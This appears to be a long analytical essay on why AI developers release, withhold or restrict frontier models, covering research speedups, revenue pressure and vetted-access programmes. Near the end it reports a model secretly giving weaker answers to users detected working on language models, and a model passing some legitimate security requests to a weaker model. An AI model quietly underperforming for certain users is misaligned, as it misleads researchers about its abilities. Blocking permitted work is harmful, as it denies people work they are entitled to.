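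The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate also depends on models that customers can't use. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The rest of the evidence comes from Model 2 and two later models, which METR calls Models 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so they may simply not have been ready to sell when METR published its report on 5 November.

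Anthropic was more cautious in August, when it described a significant speedup that fell short of a doubling in the public version of its risk report. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it is poor evidence that the speedup was small.

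Some earlier scepticism also now looks mistaken, at least for Anthropic. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

### The value of a few more points

These figures allow a very rough estimate of what a better model adds. Anthropic's models gained about 30 points on its index in the year to October 2026, at 1.9 times the old rate of 15.7 points a year. If METR is right, additional AI help made research about 67% faster over the same period, or roughly 2% for each point. At that rate, Model 2's reported lead of 1.5 points over Mythos 5 would make research about 3% faster, and Mythos Preview's lead of 8 points over Opus 4.6 about 16% faster.

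In the first half of 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $12 billion a year on compute alone for training, research and internal use. Three percent of that is $360 million, and 16% is $1.9 billion. These may be underestimates, because getting 3% more progress by adding chips probably takes more than 3% more chips, and finishing a model sooner also brings in sales sooner. But staff were also getting better at using agents during that year, so the models themselves may account for less than the full 2% per point.

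### Why using a model doesn't require withholding it

Let $U$ be the value of a model to its developer's own research. If the developer keeps the model internal, it gets $U$. If it also sells the model, it gets

$$U + R - C - H,$$

where $R$ is the profit from sales, $C$ is the research it gives up because customers occupy its chips, and $H$ is the harm from helping rivals do research. It should sell when $R > C + H$. The value $U$ is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A model could double the speed of a company's research and still be worth selling, if customers use few chips and rivals gain little.

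The loss $C$ depends on how scarce chips are and is rarely zero, because researchers easily find other uses for them. For example, in August, after OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

A developer's staff also get more from a model than customers would. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal models that run with fewer safeguards, read private code and start training runs. A competitor that buys access gets none of this, although it can connect the model to its own code.

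A company can keep a research tool to itself while selling the models inside it, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. By May 2025 Google had been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year. Google Cloud did not offer the system to customers until December 2025, when it opened a private preview to selected customers, but the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve were available throughout. Google may have needed the time to turn AlphaEvolve into a product. Google is less likely to have been trying to keep the idea from rivals, since it published the method seven months before the preview, and programmers soon wrote open-source imitations.

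### What would a rival gain from buying it?

A rival that buys a model gains only as much as that model improves on the best one it could otherwise use, whether its own internal model or another company's product. That improvement is often small. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described this as another change in which company leads.

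Suppose a rival needs four months to get an equally good model, and each point of difference speeds up its research by 2% until then. If sales would bring in $400 million a month after serving costs, as in the earlier example about copying, withholding the model for those four months would cost its developer $1.6 billion.

| Lead over the rival's best alternative | Rival's research speeds up by | Progress the rival gains in four months | What a month of lead must be worth for withholding to pay |
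|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 3% | About 4 days | $13.3 billion |
| 5 points | 10% | About 12 days | $4 billion |
| 8 points | 16% | About 19 days | $2.5 billion |
| 15 points | 30% | About 36 days | $1.3 billion |

The staff polls suggest a similar range. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, up from about 6 times with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If AI affects 60% of the work, that doubling raises the overall speed of research from 2.0 to 2.2 times what it would be without AI, a gain of 11%.

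The table probably overstates what a large competitor would gain, because the competitor would have to send its code and ideas to another AI developer to get the full benefit. But the table counts only one competitor, and selling a model could help several at once. A small developer with no strong model of its own would also gain more, unless it could buy a similar model elsewhere.

A developer can refuse to serve a competitor and keep selling to everyone else. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms against building competing services by using Claude Code, and that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A ban like this is easier to enforce against research use than against distillation, because a rival can collect transcripts through fake accounts, but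 a large company is unlikely to run its daily research through them.

Anthropic seems to guard its methods more closely than its models. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive and "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Yet four days after METR's report, the company began selling Fable 5.2, a new model that can help with research.

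The estimate of 2% per point would be far too low if a small improvement let a model take over a kind of work that now needs people, such as choosing which experiments to run. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 60% of the work 12 times faster, research runs at 2.2 times its original speed; if it does so for 90% of the work, research runs at 5.7 times its original speed. A rival that could buy such a model would gain months of progress instead of days. METR found that Anthropic's models still contributed mainly as assistants in October, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

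## What pushes developers to release quickly?

A model kept for internal research may speed up the next model, but it brings in no money, and the developer still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the Claude models as the company's main source of income. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, according to The Indian Express.

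OpenAI needs sales to grow even faster. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $190 billion a year. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Even if revenue triples on schedule, investors or lenders will have to cover the rest of the computing bill, and they will want to see continued growth.

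The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI's growth sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, taking its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, to $50 billion. At the end of November the figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month.

The Journal's unnamed sources largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, but that model went on sale on 17 November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. GPT-6.1 Astra should have gone on sale in October, and its absence may have cost OpenAI more than GPT-6.2's weak debut did. Customers may also have moved from GPT-6 Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

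### Customers who can leave

A developer with long contracts could hold back a model for a few months without losing much revenue. Some Anthropic customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

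If the same share held in the third quarter, these customers were spending about $1 billion a week. If a rival released a better model and a tenth of that spending moved to it for three months, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion in revenue. An equally good internal model would not prevent the loss, because customers can compare only the models they can buy.

Customers can also switch providers fairly easily. Hindustan Times reports that cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. All three companies build or sell competing models. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises customers to resist long contracts.

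So far most of Anthropic's customers have stayed and spent more. Those who were already buying in September 2025 were, as a group, spending about nine times as much a year later, even after accounting for those who left. Anthropic also depends less on a few buyers. Customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first. These figures are good evidence of demand for Claude, but they don't show what customers would do if Anthropic fell clearly behind its competitors.

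### What does a three-month delay cost?

Epoch AI found that the top model on its capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model held the top position for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the second longest, for just over three months.

Suppose a model would earn $a$ a week while it leads and $b$ a week afterwards, and would lead for $L$ weeks if its developer released it now. If rivals' schedules don't change, delaying it by $d$ weeks costs

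$$a\min(d,L) + b\max(d-L,0).$$

Let $a$ be $100 million and $b$ be $25 million, and suppose the developer will replace the model after 26 weeks regardless of when it goes on sale. The table shows the model's earnings, in millions of dollars, with a typical lead and with a lead as long as GPT-4's.

| Delay | Earnings with a 7-week lead | Share lost | Earnings with a year-long lead | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
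| None | 1,175 | 0% | 2,600 | 0% |
| 4 weeks | 775 | 34% | 2,200 | 15% |
| 7 weeks | 475 | 60% | 1,900 | 27% |
| 13 weeks | 325 | 72% | 1,300 | 50% |

A three-month delay costs a developer with a seven-week lead $850 million, nearly three-quarters of what the model would have earned. The model reaches customers six weeks after a competitor has overtaken it. A developer with a year-long lead loses more, $1.3 billion, but still sells the best model on the market for three months. If each model had cost $1 billion to train, only the developer with the longer lead would recover that cost after the delay.

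Each week of delay costs a developer $100 million during the first seven weeks and $25 million after that. A developer that has already lost its lead therefore has less reason to hurry, and may prefer to skip the release and work on the next model.

The seven-week figure probably exaggerates the pressure. A model can lose the top position to its own developer's next model, so a company's lead may last longer than any one model's. Many customers also wouldn't notice a lead of half a point on an index, or wouldn't rebuild their software to use the leading model. If customers react slowly, $b$ is closer to $a$, and the developer loses less by missing the lead itself.

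### OpenAI's code red

In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important benchmarks, and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. Altman introduced daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams. OpenAI delayed work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

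GPT-5.2 followed almost at once. Epoch AI dates its Pro version to 11 December, no more than ten days or so after the declaration.

That is too short a time to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have had most of GPT-5.2 already. The code red could still have changed the model's release date or how much late tuning it got. But GPT-5.2 may have been due in December anyway, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was withholding a finished model until Google forced a release.

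OpenAI delayed advertising in ChatGPT to work on the product itself, presumably because it thought losing users to Google would cost more than a few months of advertising revenue. Advertising was an obvious way to earn more from existing users, and after its launch in 2026 it reached $3 billion in annualized revenue.

Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had plenty of income from other businesses, but much of it came from search, which people might use less if a chatbot could answer their questions.

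### Why did Anthropic's growth slow?

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. The slowdown was milder in dollars, as Anthropic added about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. People have offered at least five explanations for the slowdown.

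- **Weaker products.** Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, had concerns about data retention with Fable, and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Astra can't have mattered much, since it was on sale for less than four weeks of the quarter. The complaints about Opus are more plausible.
- **Lower prices.** Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's growth. Without them revenue would have risen by about 52%, so they explain only about 5 points of a 97-point fall.
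- **Customers' own tools.** Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were using more of their own AI tools. But each of Anthropic's five biggest customers spent a record amount in the third quarter, so if Meta and Microsoft are among them, they were still buying more from Anthropic.
- **Less revenue from rule-breakers.** Between 5% and 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules, including by distilling its models. Losing all such revenue at the second quarter's level would have reduced growth by another 7 points or so.
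- **Cooling demand.** Inc. Russia cites a survey of nearly 400 companies in which one in four had delayed or cancelled AI projects. The survey took place in April and May, when Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling, so it is poor evidence for a slowdown that came later.

Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage drops in the summer. If Anthropic really had more demand than its chips could serve, as it told investors, the shortage may have limited its sales regardless of what customers thought of its models.

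The product explanation loosely fits what came next. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and investor Gavin Baker cited faster growth in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. If weaker products were the problem, Anthropic had a commercial reason to sell Model 2, its stronger internal model. Model 2 may have been unsuitable as a product, but competition evidently didn't force Anthropic to release every model it had.

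Investors reacted more strongly than customers. Within days of seeing the third-quarter figures, some cut the valuation they expected for Anthropic from around $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. Raising $100 billion means selling 5% of the company at a $2 trillion valuation, but 6.7% at $1.5 trillion. A company that plans to raise money repeatedly therefore has a reason to release a good model before each round.

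### Users' feedback and staff recognition

Customers also find problems that employees miss. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. 5,000 employees having 20 conversations a day each would run into it about once every ten days. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, who would run into it 1,200 times a week even if they had only one conversation each. Customers also ask about things that few software engineers would think to try.

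OpenAI had tested GPT-6.2 and forecast much higher sales than it got, so it probably learned something from customers' reactions that it hadn't learned internally. But nobody has published a good estimate of how much this kind of feedback improves the next model. Developers can also simulate customers with their own models, which should make some of the feedback less valuable.

Staff may also be a source of pressure, though the evidence is thin. Researchers build their reputations on work that other people can see, so a company that never releases anything might struggle to hire or keep them. Developers can partly satisfy researchers' wish for visible work without selling the model, as OpenAI did by publishing the mathematics manuscripts.

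Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is a counterexample. It discourages employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It still grew from about 20 employees in 2025 to more than 50 by August 2026. But the company is tiny, and people who join it presumably mind secrecy less than most.

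Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in releasing quickly. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Until then, much of their wealth depends on a share price that could fall if customers leave.

### Which developers can afford to wait?

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar amounts of money and very different losses.

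| Developer | Latest revenue | Latest quarterly operating loss | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion in the third quarter | $567 million | $131.8 billion at the end of September, before its share sale |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year at November's pace | About $13.5 billion | More than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September |
| Safe Superintelligence | No known product sales | Not published | $7 billion to $8 billion raised in total |

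Anthropic could easily have survived a bad quarter. Its reserves would have covered nearly two years of compute commitments at the coming year's rate with no sales, leaving aside salaries and other costs, based on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that by June it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

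OpenAI has less financial room. If it kept losing $13.5 billion a quarter, $130 billion would last a little under two and a half years. This estimate is rough because the loss includes shares given to staff, which use no cash, while payments for compute are due to rise steeply. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

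OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise more money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. It had reportedly secured the first $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, while it was seeking the original $30 billion, so a company that badly needs growth can hold back a model if it thinks releasing it would be worse.

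Google and Meta depend least on selling models, because advertising funds most of what they do. They can keep a model internal for a year and still pay their staff. But Exame reports that doubts about the return on AI spending hurt their shares too, and releasing a model that people use is one way to answer those doubts.

Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest in holding back releases, saying it wouldn't release any product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Investors gave it $1 billion within four months, and its valuation later reached $32 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia bought a stake in the company that would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

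Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 new research companies that had raised $23 billion in total, though fewer than 35% of the companies had a commercial product. A developer can raise money without selling anything, but so far only on a modest scale. Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion since it was founded, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first six months of 2026. The money raised by all 29 companies would pay for about seven months of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate.

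Even these investors may not wait indefinitely. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August that some of Safe Superintelligence's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Baker, one of the backers, said a first model was days away. In October the company still named a safe superintelligence as its only product on its website.

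### Does more capital weaken the pressure?

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest ever. The company priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Nvidia and Google. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* gives a later total of $93.5 billion for the public offering, which is 15% more, the usual size of the banks' option to sell extra shares.

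Fear of running out of cash can't have been the main reason Anthropic released models quickly. Even before the sale, it didn't need next month's revenue to pay next month's bills. In principle, having this much money should let it keep a model internal for longer, but with more than $130 billion in hand, it released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

Capital can even add to the pressure, because developers use it to commit to more compute. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are several times its reserves, even after the share sale, so it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing. Digitec calculates that growth of 47% a quarter would bring in about $200 billion in revenue over the next year, but expects growth to slow. Blackstone, an investment firm, expects Anthropic's credit rating to be just below investment grade, which would make borrowing more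 expensive.

Public shareholders can't order Anthropic to release anything. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders can only sell their stock, which matters if the company wants to issue more shares or pay staff with them.

The share price has so far been too erratic for managers to learn much from it. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That 65% rise in just over a week reflects much more than the company's release schedule.

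Quarterly results will probably matter more than daily share prices. If Anthropic holds back a model and revenue stalls, everyone can see the stall and ask about it. That creates pressure to sell something profitable, which may not be the strongest model. Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritize cost efficiency over greater capability in Claude Code for a while. If that is right, public shareholders could push the company to release cheap, efficient models quickly but give it little reason to sell an expensive one.

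OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that Altman said he wanted to "get our feet under us" first. He also told CNBC that he wanted to focus on the mission without the challenges of being a newly public company. As a private company, OpenAI has no daily share price and gets less publicity, but its private investors had already noticed the missing growth and were offering less money at a lower valuation.

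## What do limited previews, premium tiers and vetted access achieve?

A developer that needs revenue but has reason to hold a model back can sell it to some customers and refuse the rest. It can select them by price, as with the most expensive consumer plans, which are open to anyone who pays. It can also select by identity, accepting only people who prove that they work in security or biology, or by purpose, allowing a company to use the model to attack its own network but nobody else's. Or it can limit access to partners it invites. Most programmes combine two or three of these methods.

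Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* traces limited releases back to 2019, when OpenAI initially released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because it feared misinformation.

### The programmes and their terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing by invitation in April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. It gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to these partners and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of roughly $2 million each, to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

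In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded scheme with three tiers, all of which include the newest Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

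| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

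Within six months, then, Anthropic went from about 50 invited organisations to accepting applications from individual bug hunters.

Everyone else gets Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so a customer outside security and biology loses very little. However, when Fable 5 came out in June, it passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and an Anthropic product manager told Axios that these would include some legitimate security work.

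OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI extended the program in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers also got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview.

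OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. It offered the model only to "qualified customers" with strict internal controls against misuse, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site carrying a report from TIME.

Applicants to Google's Fairwind Program go through their Google Cloud account team, so they need an existing relationship with Google. Those who aren't yet customers get a link to become one. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a rule that only a partner's internal security staff may use the model. Gemini 4 Argon went to these partners first, on 30 September.

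The restrictions on Argon and GPT-6 Astra were brief. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and opened it to paying subscribers that month, with its advanced cyber abilities blocked. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google widened access to Argon after two weeks.

| Model | First customers | Later customers |
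|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos line | About 50 organisations | About 200 organisations, then approved security professionals and life scientists |
| OpenAI's cyber models | Selected organisations | Members of the highest vetted tiers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners, testers and government users | Paid API customers, AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |

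Consumer plans ration the strongest models by price. Free users of Claude can't use Fable, and subscribers to the $20 Pro plan pay extra to use it. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 a month, which lets subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Ultra, the plan above Max, doubles that allowance. OpenAI sells three Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast, a faster way of running Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol that uses up the subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate.

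### Why sell to the top tenth?

Suppose 1,000 customers would each keep one chip busy for a month. A hundred of them would pay up to $5,000 for this, and the other 900 would pay up to $800. The last two columns show what the developer has left after subtracting the opportunity cost of the chips.

| Policy | Chips used | Revenue | Revenue per chip | Left if a chip could earn $500 elsewhere | Left if a chip could earn $1,000 elsewhere |
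|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge everyone $800 | 1,000 | $800,000 | $800 | $300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Charge $5,000, so only the top tenth buy | 100 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| Charge the top tenth $5,000 and the rest $800 | 1,000 | $1,220,000 | $1,220 | $720,000 | $220,000 |

Selling to the top tenth earns over six times as much per chip as selling to everyone at one price. If chips were free, the developer would still prefer to sell to everyone. But once a chip could earn more than about $333 elsewhere, a developer that charges a single price does better by serving only the top tenth.

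A developer that can charge different buyers different prices, which economists call price discrimination, should instead serve all 1,000 customers until a chip is worth $800 elsewhere. So when chips are moderately scarce, price discrimination gives the poorer customers access they would otherwise lose. When chips are very scarce, it makes no difference to them, because the most they would pay, $800, is less than the chip is worth elsewhere.

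Customers who would pay $5,000 won't say so. A developer can get around this by selling a full version and a cheaper, weaker one, and letting customers choose. Suppose the weaker version is worth $2,000 to a customer in the top tenth and sells for $800. That customer would gain $1,200 by buying it, so the developer can charge at most $3,800 for the full version. The developer would therefore like the weaker version to be nearly useless to its richest customers but perfectly good for everyone else.

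ChatGPT's $500 plan is a good example of charging more to customers who value speed. A student can wait for an answer, while a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour may happily pay to avoid waiting. Fast replies also cost more to supply, which explains part of the high price.

Anthropic doesn't charge security companies a premium for Mythos, even though Fable's safeguards block the work for which they might pay most. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 68% less than Mythos Preview cost, and less than the $10 and $50 that claudefa.st, an unofficial guide, lists for Fable 5. Anthropic may earn more from these customers in other ways, such as heavier use or the Enterprise plan that Claude Security requires. But if the main purpose of vetting were to charge a high price, the price should have stayed high.

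### Three gains from staggered release

Nine days after Glasswing's launch, The Economist argued in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) that restricted releases offered developers benefits beyond safety. Restricting a model makes it harder to copy, lets the developer ration scarce chips, and takes power back from companies that build applications on other people's models. The Economist expected staggered release to become the norm for frontier models, and Google's handling of Argon gives that prediction some support.

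Limiting Mythos Preview to chosen organisations may have helped protect it from copying. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude took place while this restriction was in force, so it presumably collected answers from weaker Claude models. However, some unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos, according to the TIME report.

Limited access can still produce a lot of text to copy. If Glasswing's partners spent half of the $100 million in credits on output at Mythos Preview's price, they would receive 400 billion tokens, as much as Lambert's highest estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February. The protection came from limiting who received the text, though the partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build competing models.

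The protection against copying was also brief. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, and anyone with an account could then collect its answers on most subjects. Only the security and biology work that Fable's safeguards block remained harder to copy.

In August, Anthropic introduced a more restricted form of access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, receive findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5 but can't prompt the model themselves. Anthropic designed this restriction to prevent misuse. It should also hinder a rival, which would get a list of patches instead of answers to its own questions.

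Limited previews can ration scarce chips. The Economist took Mythos Preview's high price as a sign that the model strained Anthropic's infrastructure, and expected the company to admit customers as capacity allowed. Capacity also affects access to Anthropic's other products. When the company secured the use of a SpaceX data centre, it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code and stopped cutting them at busy times, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

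Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices, but in July it reversed course for Max subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the original plan to a lack of compute and the reversal to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. He wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve the model. If he is right, Anthropic had chips it could use for Fable all along, but preferred to use them for something else until competition gave customers a good reason to leave.

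A shortage of computing capacity also can't explain why Mythos is still restricted. Fable 5.2 is the same model, so its tokens should take about the same chip time, and Anthropic sells them to any paying customer. The $100 million in credits is further evidence against a shortage, since a company very short of capacity wouldn't normally give that much away. However, the amount is small next to the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving in half a year.

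**Power over applications.** The Economist's example was Cursor, a coding tool that lets companies switch between models without retraining their staff. If Cursor can't get access to a model, some of its customers might move to Claude Code or Codex. For coding, this advantage faded once Fable 5 reached the API in June. OpenAI ended Cursor's access in November, after SpaceX bought Cursor, but that decision concerned only one customer. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, reports that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract.

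The Economist's argument holds up much better in security. Anthropic's own Claude Security could scan with Mythos 5 from 21 August, the day Anthropic announced that partners' tools would get it "soon". Since October, companies have needed a separate approval for each product that uses Mythos to serve clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model. It therefore decides which of its competitors in this market may use its best model, and for what. Preventing misuse is a good reason for these rules, but they would help Anthropic's product even if that were the only reason.

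The Economist also called exclusivity a powerful marketing tool, and marketing may have been the most immediate benefit. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender was asking its chief executive how to join. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

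### Who loses?

Small firms have trouble meeting the requirements for Red Team Access. A young testing company without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Such a company can't qualify in its first year, however skilled its testers are, but it can apply for Defense Access.

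An excluded firm may also lose business to a competitor that got in. The analyst firm Futurum Group writes in *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* that admission is starting to influence which security vendors customers choose. Escape, a security company, announced its entry into OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes on consecutive days. There is no good measurement of how much business shifts as a result. An analyst firm's opinion and a vendor's own blog are weak evidence, though companies wouldn't advertise their admission if they thought buyers didn't care.

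Exclusion harms firms less when they use the same software as the partners. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a web browser, every user gets the patch. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But only banks in the programme can use Mythos to search the software they wrote themselves.

Foreign customers' access depends on American decisions. The US government helps review Specialized Access applications, and OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance early so they could sign up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. During the summer, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told TIME that legitimate researchers are harder to define outside American institutions, which may be unfair to scientists abroad.

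Independent researchers can apply to the lowest of Anthropic's three security tiers, but those who study AI face a separate restriction. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a critical commentary, describes how Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for users it detected working on language models. After a backlash, Anthropic began to disclose the restriction but kept it in place. The policy affects academics as well as the competitors it might be expected to hinder. While it was secret, a researcher could have published misleading results about what Fable 5 can do.

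### What the developers reply

Anthropic accepts that its early programme was too small. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, Anthropic argued that the most important defenders should get a head start because nobody had yet built safeguards good enough for general release, and other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

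OpenAI offers two versions. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told an event in April that a widely available model with strong safeguards would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI, while vetted defenders would get the permissive version. A spokesperson said of GPT-Rosalind that trusted access gets more capable systems to vetted users sooner.

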